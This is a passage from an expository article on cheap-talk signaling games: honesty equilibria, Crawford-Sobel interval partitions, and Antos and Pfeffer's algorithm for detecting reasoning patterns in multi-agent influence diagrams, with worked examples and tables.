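Now suppose S reports V honestly and R adopts the reform that S names. R always picks the good reform and gets 1. S gets 1 whichever reform it names, so it can't gain by lying. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium and is better for both agents than silence, even though S is indifferent to V.

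The argument from the running game doesn't apply because R now has three options. S values the two reforms equally, so it is equally willing to send either report. R still responds differently to the two reports, because it wants each reform in different circumstances.

S has no motive to make its report match V, so the claim about motives still holds. But it does not follow that the report carries no information. With only two reports available, S's decision is unmotivated in the technical sense, since both reports are worth 1 to S.

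The theorem fails without WD strategies if S can also send a blank message. Suppose R learns nothing from a blank and adopts neither reform. S then gets 0 from a blank and 1 from a report, so its decision is motivated. But the decision is part of none of the four patterns, because no open path runs from V to $U_S$ once S's decision is given. S has a reason to send a report but no reason to make it honest. The report's effect depends on S reporting honestly anyway, which a WD strategy does not allow. In their paper on Bayesian games, Antos and Pfeffer restate the theorem without mentioning WD strategies, and in that form it is too strong.

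Antos and Pfeffer's card game also has an informative equilibrium if we leave out its third player. The sender gets \$10, \$5 or \$2 when the receiver answers high, medium or low, and the receiver gets \$10 for a correct answer. Suppose the sender truthfully says whether the card is medium. If it is, the receiver says medium and the sender gets \$5. If it isn't, high and low are equally likely, and the receiver can say high 3/8 of the time and low otherwise. This also gives the sender \$5 on average, so the sender has no reason to lie. The receiver gets \$6.67 on average, twice what it could expect without the message.

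### When the sender has a favorite

The think tank can pass on information even if it prefers one reform. Suppose S now gets a payoff of 2 from reform 2 and still gets 1 from reform 1. Fully honest reporting is no longer an equilibrium, because if R believed every report, S would always report 2.

But there is an equilibrium in which S reports 2 whenever V is 2 and also half the time when V is 1. R knows that a report of 1 is true, so it adopts reform 1, and S gets 1. After a report of 2, R's belief that reform 2 is good is

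$$P(V = 2 \mid \text{report } 2) = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = \frac{2}{3}$$

At exactly 2/3, R is indifferent between adopting reform 2 and adopting neither. If it adopts reform 2 half the time, a report of 2 is worth $0.5 \times 2 = 1$ to S, the same as a report of 1, so S is willing to mix its reports in the required way.

S gets 1, compared with 0 under silence. R gains 1 when it receives a report of 1, which happens a quarter of the time, and expects to gain nothing after a report of 2. R's expected utility is therefore 0.25, which is still better than under silence.

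Lipnowski and Ravid describe this as gaining credibility by degrading self-serving information. If reports of 2 were always honest, S would prefer sending 2 to sending 1. False reports of 2 make that report less convincing, so R acts on it less often, until S no longer prefers it. In their version, the lawmaker needs to be 75% confident in a reform, and the think tank falsely recommends its favorite a third of the time.

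Their main theorem establishes how much such a sender can gain. S can obtain a given payoff above what it would get under silence in some equilibrium if and only if some way of informing R would give S at least that much after every message. This way of informing R need not be an equilibrium itself. In the reform game, full honesty would give S 1 after one report and 2 after the other, so S can obtain 1. It can't obtain more, because R's beliefs have to average out to 50%. After at least one message, R must therefore think reform 2 is at most 50% likely to be good, and won't adopt it.

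The same test confirms the result for the running game at $t = 0$. S gets something only if R is willing to guess H after every message. R would then have to believe H is at least 50% likely after each message, which is impossible because those beliefs average 40%.

The theorem also has a geometric form. Let $\mu$ be the probability R gives to reform 2 being good, and let $v(\mu)$ be the most S could get from an R with that belief:

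$$v(\mu) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mu \le 1/3 \\ 0 & \text{if } 1/3 < \mu < 2/3 \\ 2 & \text{if } \mu \ge 2/3 \end{cases}$$

Sending different messages splits R's initial belief of 1/2 into several beliefs that average 1/2. S must get the same payoff from each of them, since otherwise it would send only the messages with a higher payoff. The points for these beliefs on a graph of $v$ must therefore lie on a horizontal line. A line at height 1 runs from $\mu = 0$ to $\mu = 2/3$, where R is indifferent, so S's payoff can be anything from 0 to 2. The initial belief lies between these points, so S gets 1. If S could commit to its reporting rule in advance, it could also use sloping lines and would get 1.75.

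### Comparisons and other credible statements

*Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) showed that an expert who cares only about the receiver's action can always make credible comparative statements when the information has several dimensions. For example, a seller who would always call a single product good can still credibly say which of two products is better, because praising one lowers the buyer's opinion of the other.

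We can picture the proof for two dimensions on a map. V is a point on the map, and R's action is its best estimate of where V is. Suppose we draw a line across the map, and S says which side V is on. R's estimate is then the average location on that side. S will usually prefer one of the two estimates. But if we rotate the line through half a turn, the two sides change places, and S's preference reverses. At some angle in between, S must be indifferent between the estimates, so S has no reason to lie about which side V is on.

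Such communication doesn't always benefit S. *Clearly Biased Experts* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh 2008), an earlier version of the paper, found that S always gains from it if S's preferences are quasiconvex and does better to stay silent if they are quasiconcave. Without information from S, R's estimate would lie between the estimates that the two messages produce. S gets the same payoff from either message, so it gains from talking if it likes the in-between estimate less (the quasiconvex case) and loses if it likes that estimate more (the quasiconcave case).

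The reform game can also show S losing from communication. Suppose the think tank (S) likes the status quo and gets 1 if R adopts neither reform and 0 if R adopts either. Honest reporting is still an equilibrium, since S gets 0 from both reports. R gets 1, but S would have been better off if R had ignored the report. Refusing to report doesn't necessarily help S, because R might interpret a refusal as a report of 1.

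Lipnowski and Ravid give another example with a single quantity. A broker knows how much of an asset an investor should hold and earns a fee proportional to how much the investor trades. If the investor's current holding is right on average, the broker can credibly say whether the ideal holding is above or below a certain level.

Suppose the ideal holding is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the investor holds 0.5, and the fee is 0.05 per unit traded. Before the fee, the investor's loss is half the squared distance from the ideal. If the broker says the ideal is above 0.5, the investor expects it to be 0.75 and moves to 0.70, stopping short because of the fee. If the broker says it is below 0.5, the investor moves to 0.30. The broker earns 0.01 either way, so has no reason to lie about the direction. But the broker could not credibly say how far the investor should move, because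 a larger trade would always bring a larger fee.

### Is indifference a good enough reason to be informative?

WD strategies exclude all of these equilibria, since each requires a sender to act on information that makes no difference to it. The main argument for excluding them is that an indifferent S has only a weak reason to be informative. According to *Robust Communication* (2025), such a sender has no incentive to be honest, because it must be indifferent between all the messages it could send in equilibrium.

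In the reform game, S's payoff gives it no reason to report truthfully. If S reports honestly 90% of the time, R still adopts whatever S recommends and S still gets 1, but R's expected utility drops from 1 to 0.7. If S reports honestly only two-thirds of the time, R's expected utility drops to 0 and S still gets 1.

Honest reporting is also very sensitive to S's exact payoffs. If reform 2 pays S 1.01 instead of 1, and R knows this, R must adopt reform 2 only about 99% of the time after a report of 2 to keep S indifferent. But R is willing to adopt the reform only some of the time if it is exactly 2/3 confident in it. S must therefore send enough false reports of 2 to lower R's confidence to 2/3, just as when reform 2 pays S 2. R's highest expected payoff in any equilibrium falls from 1 to 0.25, however small the bonus is.

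Even this fails if R is uncertain about the bonus. Suppose reform 2 pays S $1 + x$, where $x$ is a small number, positive or negative, that only S knows. It is independent of V and can take any value in a continuous range. If R responds differently to two messages, at most one value of $x$ makes S indifferent between them. For every other value, S strictly prefers one message and sends it whatever V is. R then learns about S's tastes from the reports but nothing about the reforms, so R adopts neither.

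| What reform 2 pays S | S's utility in R's best equilibrium | R's utility in that equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.01, known to R | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2, known to R | 1 | 0.25 |
| Slightly more or less than 1, known only to S | 0 | 0 |

Diehl and Kuzmics (2014), in *The (non-)robustness of influential cheap talk equilibria*, proved a similar general result for the games Chakraborty and Harbaugh studied. If the receiver is even slightly uncertain about the sender's preferences in this way, the only remaining equilibrium is babbling, in which the message carries no information and the receiver ignores it.

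Diehl and Kuzmics also found that if lying slightly reduces the sender's utility, some informative equilibria disappear but others become robust to this uncertainty. For instance, suppose that a false report reduces S's utility by 0.05 and that $x$ is always between $-0.04$ and $0.04$. If R believes the reports, S does strictly better by telling the truth, because it would lose more by lying than it could gain by getting its preferred reform.

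This result fits the defense of WD strategies quite well. A penalty for lying adds arrows from V and $D_S$ to $U_S$, since S's payoff then depends on whether its report matches V. Honesty becomes robust in this example because S now cares slightly about V.

The informative equilibria are still equilibria, however, and they can be better for everyone. In the original reform game, WD strategies leave both agents with 0, the worst either can do in any equilibrium. If the think tank and the lawmaker could agree beforehand on how to interpret reports, they would both choose honest reporting, and S would have no reason to break the agreement. Antos and Pfeffer acknowledge that their method can lose efficient equilibria, and they give a three-player card game in which the lost equilibrium is better for one player and no worse for the others. But the sender always sends the same message in that equilibrium,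 so the players lose a useful convention and not any information.

Antos and Pfeffer consider WD strategies a reasonable assumption for computational agents, but say it is unclear whether people behave this way or also respond to signals that shouldn't matter to them. The assumption is therefore best understood as a way of choosing among equilibria. Rationality alone doesn't require it. If V has no open path to $U_S$, S gains nothing by making its report match V, but R may still benefit from listening if it has reason to expect honesty, such as an established convention.

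Those grounds can be stronger if R has some information of its own. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) studies games where the receiver has a little private information. This changes the sender's highest possible payoff in some games but not in others, and where it does, different informative equilibria may still survive.

R's own information can even make S strictly prefer honesty. Suppose again that S gets 1 from either reform, but its research identifies the good reform only 70% of the time. R has an independent test that is right 60% of the time, too unreliable to justify adopting a reform by itself. If S reports what its research found and the test agrees, R is 78% confident in S's recommendation and adopts it. If the test disagrees, R is only 61% confident and adopts neither reform.

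S now wants its report to agree with R's test. The test agrees with S's research with probability $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.54$, so S gets 0.54 by reporting honestly and 0.46 by reporting the opposite. R gets 0.18, and both would get 0 if R ignored the reports. S would still be honest if reform 2 gave it 1.1, since falsely reporting 2 would then get it only about 0.51.

S's utility is the same function of R's decision as before, and V is still not one of its arguments. But the graph now has an open path from V through R's test and R's decision to $U_S$. V matters to S because it affects how R will respond to the report, so the fourth condition holds and a WD strategy allows S to tell the truth.

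## Finding signaling in a diagram by algorithm

The conditions for signaling are easy to check by hand in a graph with five nodes, but a game with dozens of decisions has too many paths to check this way. Antos and Pfeffer published an algorithm in 2008 that tests every decision for all four reasoning patterns and deletes the parts of the graph that give no agent a reason to prefer one action over another. The smaller game is easier to solve, and a list of the patterns can help explain why agents act as they do.

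### Testing decisions and pruning arrows

The algorithm starts by assuming that every decision is effective, then alternates between two phases:

1. **Testing.** It checks each decision for the four patterns. If a decision has none, the algorithm turns it into a chance node that picks every action with equal probability, and deletes the arrows into it. This can break a path that another decision relied on, so the algorithm repeats the tests until no more decisions drop out.
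2. **Pruning.** It deletes information arrows, which are the arrows into the remaining decisions, if the observation cannot help the agent.

If either phase changed anything, the algorithm runs both again.

In the running game at $t = 0$, S's decision fails all four tests, so the message becomes h or l with equal probability. Pruning then deletes $D_S$ → $D_R$. R's decision stays because it has a direct effect, and the next round changes nothing.

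By the theorem on WD strategies, an agent whose decision is deleted has no reason to prefer one action over another, so replacing the decision with a random choice is harmless. Antos and Pfeffer use this to prove that every equilibrium of the simplified game is also an equilibrium of the original, with the deleted decisions made at random.

### Two ways to prune

The pruning phase comes from Milch and Koller, who describe two methods. The simpler one deletes useless arrows until none are left. It can stop too early when two agents' observations matter only because of each other.

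In one example, a robot wants to eat at the same restaurant as a movie star, who wants to avoid the robot. They choose at the same time, and both can see which restaurant has the prettier sign, although neither cares about signs. Each has a reason to look at the sign as long as the other might react to it, so the method deletes neither arrow. But if both ignored the sign, neither would gain by looking.

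The other method therefore starts with no information arrows and restores only those that would help, given the arrows restored so far. Milch and Koller apply it to a version of the road game in which the landowners, two to a row, can see everything built in earlier rows. With 34 landowners, each one in the last row has $3^{33}$ possible combinations of observations, or more than five quadrillion. Deleting arrows one at a time removes nothing, because neighbors across the road want to predict each other. Starting with no arrows leaves each landowner with at most three observations, and so at most 27 combinations.

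This method requires agents to remember enough of their own past. Suppose the star chooses a restaurant on two nights and wants to choose the same one both times, but forgets the first choice by the second night. The star, but not the robot, knows which restaurant sponsored the winning youth baseball team. Using this knowledge on only one night would not help, so the method restores neither arrow. But the star could gain by going to the sponsor's restaurant on both nights, so the equilibrium without the arrows is not an equilibrium of the original game.

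Starting with no arrows also has a serious drawback, because it can miss signaling. In the running game with $t = 2$ and $g = 1$, S wants R to guess correctly. V is useless to S if R cannot see the message, because nothing S does then affects its payoff, and the message is useless to R if S cannot see V. Milch and Koller's method therefore restores neither arrow. The result is safe in their sense, since S sending random messages and R ignoring them is an equilibrium, but it rules out the equilibrium in which R learns V and both agents do better.

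### Order and running time

Antos and Pfeffer argue that the algorithm reaches the same result whatever order it works in, because deleting an arrow never creates a reasoning pattern. Every path in the smaller graph was already in the larger one, so a new pattern could appear only if the deletion unblocked a path. They argue that a deletion can't unblock a path, because it neither removes a node from the observed variables nor gives a common effect any new consequences. A decision that fails the four tests early would therefore also fail them later.

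The argument needs a qualification, because the arrows into a decision determine what the agent observes. Suppose R in the running game sees V as well as the message. V then blocks the path $D_S$ ← V → $U_R$, and deleting V → $D_R$ would open the path and create a signaling pattern. The example does not show that order matters, because V is useful to R and the algorithm would not delete this arrow. But the published proof covers the deletion of any arrow, and it should cover only arrows that the algorithm would delete.

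Signaling is the most expensive pattern to test for because the algorithm has to search for the key variable. To find a direct effect, it only has to follow arrows forward from the decision. To find signaling, it tries every combination of a receiver, a utility node for each agent and a possible key variable upstream of the sender's decision, and checks at each step whether the path is blocked. Let $C$, $D$ and $U$ be the numbers of chance, decision and utility nodes, and $E$ the number of arrows. The worst-case times for one decision, ignoring constant factors, are:

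| Pattern | Worst-case time |
|---|---|
| Direct effect | $UE$ |
| Manipulation | $DU^2E$ |
| Revealing-denying | $DU^2E^2$ |
| Signaling | $CDU^2E^2$ |

The algorithm saves time by storing the results of its blocking checks and by skipping the signaling test for any decision that already has a direct effect or takes part in manipulation. A diagram with $N$ nodes has on the order of $DN$ sets of observations that could block a path. Checking each set against $N$ nodes, with up to $E$ steps per check, takes on the order of $DN^2E$ steps per round. There are at most about $D$ rounds, so the whole algorithm takes $O(D^2N^2E)$ time.

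### The card game

Antos and Pfeffer demonstrate the algorithm on their full card game, including the third player, who sees the card and gets \$10 for predicting R's answer. R sees both S's message and the prediction before naming the card, and S's payoff depends only on R's answer.

The graph has four information arrows: V → $D_S$, V → $D_3$, $D_S$ → $D_R$ and $D_3$ → $D_R$, where V is the card and $D_3$ is the third player's decision. According to Antos and Pfeffer, S's decision is not part of any pattern, so the algorithm replaces it in the first round. The third player then has no use for the card, and R has no use for either player's choice, so pruning deletes the remaining arrows.

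They count 27 leaves (end points) in the original game tree, which splits three ways at each player's decision. The simplified game needs only two trees with 9 leaves each. With $n$ players like the third one, simplifying reduces the game from $3^{n+2}$ leaves to $n + 1$ trees with 9 leaves each. This count omits the split for the card itself. In Antos and Pfeffer's shorter paper from the same year, which uses different payoffs, the count is $3^{n+3}$, or 81 leaves when $n = 1$.

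The saving is therefore larger than the longer paper claims. With 20 players like the third one, the full tree has about 94 billion leaves, while the 21 small trees have 189 in total. The expression $D^2N^2E$ is about 83 million, so finding the simplification also takes much less computation than searching the full tree.

But the first round does not go as Antos and Pfeffer describe. S's decision passes the signaling test:

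1. S's message reaches R directly.
2. R's answer affects S's payoff.
3. The path $D_S$ ← V → $U_R$ is open, since R does not see the card.
4. The path V → $D_3$ → $D_R$ → $U_S$ is open, since S does not see the prediction and its own message is not on the path.

The decisions along the last path are effective because R and the third player directly affect their own payoffs. The algorithm therefore keeps S's decision in the first round, and the result after that depends on how it prunes.

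An algorithm that tries to delete arrows one at a time would remove none from the card game, because the card could help S or the third player predict R's answer, and either player's choice could tell R about the card. Antos and Pfeffer describe pruning this way, but their pseudocode starts with every information arrow switched off. It restores none of them in the card game, so S's decision affects nothing and drops out in the second round. The pseudocode reaches the result they report, but one round later.

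Their pseudocode also differs from Milch and Koller's method of starting with no arrows. Milch and Koller test whether an observation is informative about payoffs that the decision can affect, while the pseudocode tests whether it is informative about any of the agent's payoffs. In the running game at $t = 2$, V affects $U_S$ directly, so the pseudocode restores V → $D_S$. This makes the message informative, so the pseudocode also restores $D_S$ → $D_R$.

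| Pruning method | Running game ($t=2$, $g=1$) | Card game |
|---|---|---|
| Delete useless arrows one at a time | Keeps both information arrows | Keeps all four |
| Start with none, as Milch and Koller define it | Deletes both | Deletes all four |
| Start with none, as in Antos and Pfeffer's pseudocode | Keeps both | Deletes all four |

Read literally, the pseudocode would also never stop in these games, because it treats arrows it has already restored and decisions it has already replaced as new changes. Counting each change only once fixes this.

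### Equilibria that simplification discards

In the original card game, the third player can name the card truthfully, and R can copy that answer. R is always right and gets \$10. The third player also gets \$10, because R copies whatever it names, so it has no reason to name a different card. S gets an average of $(10 + 5 + 2)/3 = 17/3$, or about \$5.67, and its message makes no difference. Simplification removes this equilibrium because R can no longer see the third player's choice. R then has no information about the card and gets $10/3$ on average.

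Milch and Koller found the same problem in another version of their restaurant example. The star now wants only the best food, and can see where the robot goes before choosing. The robot knows which restaurant has better food, but wants only to eat with the star. Both do best if the robot goes to the better restaurant and the star follows. If the star will follow anyway, the robot loses nothing by ignoring the food. Pruning therefore deletes the robot's knowledge of the food, which leaves the star with no reason to follow.

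The method tests whether the robot could ignore the food without losing anything while the star's strategy stays fixed. It therefore misses that the star would stop following a robot that ignored the food. Milch and Koller suggest testing instead whether any agent would care if the robot ignored the food, but they left a formal definition for future work.

The shorter paper by Antos and Pfeffer has its own example of a lost equilibrium, with different payoffs. R gets \$30 for naming the card correctly, the third player gets \$30 for choosing something different from R's answer, and S gets \$10, \$5 or \$1 for high, medium or low. In the lost equilibrium, S always says high, R believes it, and the third player picks medium or low at random.

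The paper gives the payoffs to S, R and the third player as 10, 10 and 20 in the lost equilibrium, and as $17/3$, 10 and 20 when everyone chooses at random. Two of these figures are wrong. In the lost equilibrium, the third player always chooses differently from R, so it gets 30, not 20. Under random play, S gets an average of $(10 + 5 + 1)/3 = 16/3$, not $17/3$. The lost equilibrium is therefore better than random play for the third player as well as for S.

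| Equilibrium | S | R | Third player | Survives simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer paper: third player names the card, R copies | 17/3 | 10 | 10 | No |
| Longer paper: everyone chooses at random | 17/3 | 10/3 | 10/3 | Yes |
| Longer paper: R always answers high, third player predicts it | 10 | 10/3 | 10 | Yes |
| Shorter paper: S always says high, R believes it | 10 | 10 | 30 | No |
| Shorter paper: everyone chooses at random | 16/3 | 10 | 20 | Yes |
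| Shorter paper: R always answers high, third player picks another value | 10 | 10 | 30 | Yes |

In the shorter paper's example, R can still answer high every time after simplification, since all three answers are equally likely to be right, and everyone then gets the same payoffs as in the lost equilibrium. In the longer paper's game, R cannot make up the loss, because no strategy without information gives it more than $10/3$.

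### Listing the patterns to explain motives

The algorithm can also list every pattern in a game by running all four tests on each decision and recording every match instead of stopping at the first. In the game where a principal hires a worker twice, the list includes two reasons for a good worker to work hard on the first task: the worker likes the work, and it wants to signal its type. The type can serve as the key variable because it also affects how hard the worker will try on the second task, which matters to the principal.

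The list also includes manipulation of the principal by the worker. Antos and Pfeffer explain this as a bad worker pretending to be good so that a trusting principal will offer a high price for the second task. But that describes signaling, which works by changing what the principal believes. Manipulation in the technical sense changes which offer is best for the principal. People can therefore give the wrong explanation for a path the algorithm finds.

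Antos (2011), in *Human Factors in Computer Decision-Making*, advised human players using such explanations and rough estimates of how much each pattern was worth. The estimates had to come from elsewhere because the algorithm doesn't measure or rank the patterns. For example, suppose working hard on the first task lowers a bad worker's payoff by 3. The algorithm gives the same list whether pretending to be good raises the value of the second offer by 4, which makes it worthwhile, or by 2, which doesn't.

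The algorithm also reports signaling when the payoffs remove the motive, as in the running game at $g = 6$. Antos and Pfeffer suggest that examining the payoffs and probabilities could simplify games further. They leave open how much the algorithm saves in typical games, because a typical game is hard to define.

### When agents disagree about the game

The algorithm assumes that all agents agree on the game. Models of private information usually make the weaker assumption of a common prior, which means that all agents know the probability distribution from which everyone's private information and beliefs are drawn. Without a common prior, agents can be badly wrong about each other.

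For example, suppose R is certain that $g$ is 1 and believes S's messages, but $g$ is really 6. If S knows this, it always sends h and R always guesses H. S gets $0.4 \times 8 + 0.6 \times 6 = 6.8$ on average. R is right only 40% of the time, although it would be right 60% of the time if it ignored the messages.

In a 2011 paper, Antos and Pfeffer represent a Bayesian game as a set of blocks, each containing a model of the world and a set of beliefs, with arrows showing how the blocks depend on each other. According to Antos, a program can find the patterns in this graph in polynomial time, and so can address, without solving the game, questions such as whether one player would want to lie to another.

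*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) extends MAIDs to agents who have different beliefs about the game and about each other's beliefs. It proves that these diagrams are equivalent to game trees without a common prior, so the usual equilibrium concepts carry over. But the paper argues that these concepts are often unrealistic here, because they conflict with the assumption that everyone knows everyone is rational, and it proposes a solution concept based on repeated reasoning about best responses instead.

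### Software for finding the patterns

PyCID, the Python package by Fox and colleagues, can find reasoning patterns in a MAID. The user lists the arrows and says which decisions and utilities belong to each agent. The running game has six arrows when $t > 0$ and five when $t = 0$.

The user can tell $g = 1$ from $g = 6$ by adding the probabilities and payoffs and having PyCID calculate the equilibria. The version Fox and colleagues described in 2021 had a method for finding pure equilibria, in which nobody randomizes. That method would miss the informative equilibrium in Fox's job-market game, where hard workers go to university half the time. Version 0.8 added mixed equilibria for any number of players but removed some older commands, so parts of the code in the 2021 paper no longer run unchanged.

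The package's current page, also by Fox and colleagues, lists version 0.8.2, which still includes the reasoning patterns. Development appears to have slowed, as Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pycid* lists the newest release as more than two years old.

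## When costless messages are truthful despite a conflict of interest

The running game has the same graph at every $t$ above 0, so whether R should believe S depends on the payoffs and cannot be determined from the graph. The messages in this game are cheap talk, and whether they can be truthful depends only on whether $t$ is at least as large as $g$.

### Honesty in the running game

Suppose R takes both messages at face value. When V is H, the truth earns S $t + g$ and a lie earns it nothing. When V is L, the truth earns S $t$ and a lie earns it $g$. With positive payoffs, S is therefore tempted to lie only when V is L, and honest reporting is an equilibrium exactly when

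$$t \ge g$$

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, gives the general form of this condition. If R has a single best action $a_R(v)$ for each value $v$ of V, an equilibrium in which R always learns V exists if and only if

$$u_S(a_R(v), v) \ge u_S(a_R(v'), v) \quad \text{for all } v, v'$$

where $u_S(a, v)$ is S's payoff when R does $a$ and V is $v$. In other words, S must never gain by passing one value off as another. The probability of H plays no part in this.

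| | $t=8$, $g=6$ | $t=2$, $g=6$ |
|---|---|---|
| S's payoff from the truth when V is L | 8 | 2 |
| S's payoff from a believed lie when V is L | 6 | 6 |
| Is honest reporting an equilibrium? | Yes | No |
| Expected utility if S is honest and R believes it | S 10.4, R 1 | S 4.4, R 1 |
| Expected utility if R ignores the messages | S 4.8, R 0.6 | S 1.2, R 0.6 |

In both columns, S cares about V and the signaling pattern is present. But at $t = 2$, S wants R to guess H whatever V is, so R ignores the message and guesses L. S also loses by this. It would get 4.4 instead of 1.2 if it could commit to honesty, but costless messages give it no way to do so.

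At $t = g$, S is indifferent between lying and telling the truth when V is L, so it is willing to lie some of the time. Suppose $t$ and $g$ are both 6 and S sends h in half the cases where V is L. After h, R assigns H a probability of $0.4/0.7$, or 57%, and still guesses H. R is right 70% of the time. R would keep guessing H after h unless S lied in more than two-thirds of the cases where V is L.

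Honesty is never the only equilibrium, because every cheap-talk game also has a babbling equilibrium. At $t = 8$, as in the earlier case with $g = 1$, S can always send h while R always guesses L. Both agents do worse than under honesty, but neither can gain by changing only its own strategy.

At $t = 8$ there are four equilibria in which nobody randomizes. S is honest in one, honest with the labels reversed in another, and always sends the same message in the other two. Van Rooij and de Jaegher (2013), in *Argumentation with (Bounded) Rational Agents*, find the same four in a game where both players get 1 if the action fits the state, so even perfectly aligned interests don't guarantee truthful communication.

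### When the sender wants a little more than the truth

With only two guesses, S and R either agree on the best guess for a given V or want opposite ones. Often the disagreement is a matter of degree, as when a seller would like an appraisal somewhat above the item's true value. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyzed messages under this kind of conflict. In the standard example, which Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, solves in full, V is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. S sees V and sends a message, and R chooses a number $a$. Their payoffs are

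$$U_R = -(a - V)^2 \qquad U_S = -\big(a - (V + b)\big)^2$$

R wants $a$ to equal V, and S wants it to be higher by $b$, the sender's bias. Both agents know $b$.

If $b$ is above 0, S can't be fully honest in equilibrium. If R believed every number S reported, S would report $V + b$ and get what it wanted. If R responded by subtracting $b$ from every report, S would add $2b$.

R's actions can't be close together. Suppose R chooses $a_1$ after one message and a higher number, $a_2$, after another. At some value $V^*$, S is indifferent between them, so S's ideal action, $V^* + b$, is halfway between $a_1$ and $a_2$. S sends the message that leads to $a_1$ only when V is at most $V^*$. R knows this, so $a_1$ is also at most $V^*$. Then $a_1$ is at least $b$ below the halfway point, so the two actions are at least $2b$ apart. Only a limited number of actions that far apart fit between 0 and 1,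 so S's messages divide the range into intervals. Each message tells R only which interval V is in, and R chooses that interval's midpoint.

Let the cuts between intervals be $c_0 = 0 < c_1 < \dots < c_N = 1$. When V is exactly at a cut, S must be indifferent between the two neighboring messages, so its ideal lies halfway between the two midpoints:

$$c_i + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{c_{i-1} + c_i}{2} + \frac{c_i + c_{i+1}}{2}\right)$$

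Rearranging gives $c_{i+1} - c_i = (c_i - c_{i-1}) + 4b$, so each interval is longer than the one below it by $4b$. If the lowest has length $\ell$, the lengths of all $N$ intervals add up to $N\ell + 2N(N-1)b$, which must equal 1. Since $\ell$ has to be positive, an equilibrium with $N$ intervals exists only if

$$2N(N-1)b < 1$$

At $b = 0.1$, the left side is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so there can be at most two intervals. The lower interval has length $(1 - 0.4)/2 = 0.3$. S therefore says whether V is below or above 0.3, and R chooses 0.15 if it is below and 0.65 if it is above. When V is exactly 0.3, S's ideal is 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both choices.

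R's expected loss with $N$ intervals is

$$\frac{1}{12N^2} + \frac{b^2(N^2 - 1)}{3}$$

Without communication, R chooses 0.5 and expects to lose $1/12$, or about 0.083. With two intervals at $b = 0.1$, R expects to lose about 0.031. The table gives the most informative equilibrium for several levels of bias.

| Bias $b$ | Intervals | Cuts | R's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0.083 |
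| 0.2 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.061 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.031 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.003 |

The intervals grow toward the top because S wants R to choose a high number. A report of a low value goes against that wish and can be fairly precise, but a report of a high value must be vague to be credible. Jiang describes a related asymmetry in John Morgan and Phillip Stocken's 2003 model of stock analysts. If investors think an analyst might be biased toward high recommendations, the analyst can credibly communicate bad news but not good news.

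S's expected loss is always R's plus $b^2$, so before seeing V, S also prefers more intervals. At $b = 0.1$, S expects to lose about 0.093 under babbling, 0.041 with two intervals, and only 0.01 under full honesty. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, concludes that the ability to lie hurts both sides in games of this type, as it does in the running game at $t = 2$.

Crawford and Sobel prove the interval result for a much wider class of payoffs and distributions. They also state that an equilibrium exists for every number of intervals from one up to the maximum. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the original proof of this second claim without changing the theorem.

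Full honesty is impossible when V is continuous, but it can be an equilibrium when V takes only a few values. Wolitzky considers a version where V can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. At a bias of 3/16, S would pass off 0 as 1/4, which is closer to its ideal. At $b = 0.1$, it would not. When V is 0, S would like R to choose 0.1, but the truth leads R to choose 0 and the smallest lie leads R to choose 0.25, which is further from 0.1. Full honesty is therefore an equilibrium, although S and R disagree about the best action at every value of V. Similarly, a seller who has to name one of four grades may be honest even if it would exaggerate an exact figure.

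### When one side's gain is the other's loss

In the zero-sum version of the running game, ignoring the message is optimal for R. The same reasoning applies to every zero-sum game with cheap talk, so R gets its babbling payoff in every equilibrium. A message may shift R's beliefs, but never far enough to make a different action strictly better.

Wolitzky cautions that the payoffs have to be exactly opposed, because S and R may rank R's actions in opposite orders and still agree about some gambles between those actions.

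Poker is a zero-sum game in which players can learn something from an opponent's large bet. But a bet changes how much money is at stake, so it is not cheap talk. A player who bets as if a weak hand were strong risks losing more money, so the other players can't simply ignore the bet.

In zero-sum games, people may also gain from misleading others who don't play their equilibrium strategies. Feri, Meléndez-Jiménez and colleagues, in *Pooling or Fooling?*, had students play a game in which three players each hold a hidden 0 or 1 and take turns guessing the total. In one version, the last player to guess correctly wins, and the first player wins if nobody does. The first player's guess reveals nothing in equilibrium, but early players often distorted their guesses to mislead the others. They benefited from this, though less as the game went on.

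### Which equilibrium to expect

Babbling and honesty are both equilibria at $t = 8$, so we need a further argument to predict what S and R will do. Crawford and Sobel favor the equilibrium with the most intervals because both agents prefer it before S sees V. After seeing V, S may no longer prefer it. At $b = 0.1$, for example, if V is between 0.225 and 0.475, S would rather R had ignored the messages and chosen 0.5.

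Game theorists often rule out equilibria by asking what R should infer from a message that S never sends in equilibrium. *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) explains why the standard versions of this approach fail for cheap talk. Since messages don't directly affect payoffs, S can send every message some of the time without changing the outcome, which leaves R no unexpected messages to interpret.

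Joseph Farrell's *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (1993) assumes instead that S and R share a language, so R understands what a new message means and only has to decide whether to believe it. Suppose S unexpectedly says that V is in some set. R should believe this if S would gain from being believed when V is in that set and not otherwise. An equilibrium is neologism-proof if no such credible message exists.

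Suppose the agents in the running game are babbling, R always guesses L, and S announces in new words that V is H. At $t = 8$, if R believed the announcement, S's payoff would rise from 0 to 14 when V is H but fall from 8 to 6 when V is L. S would therefore make the announcement only if it had seen H, so R should believe it, and babbling is not neologism-proof. Honest reporting is neologism-proof, because S already gets the guess it prefers for both values of V. At $t = 2$, S would also gain from being believed when V is L, since its payoff would rise from 2 to 6. R should therefore disregard the announcement, and babbling is neologism-proof.

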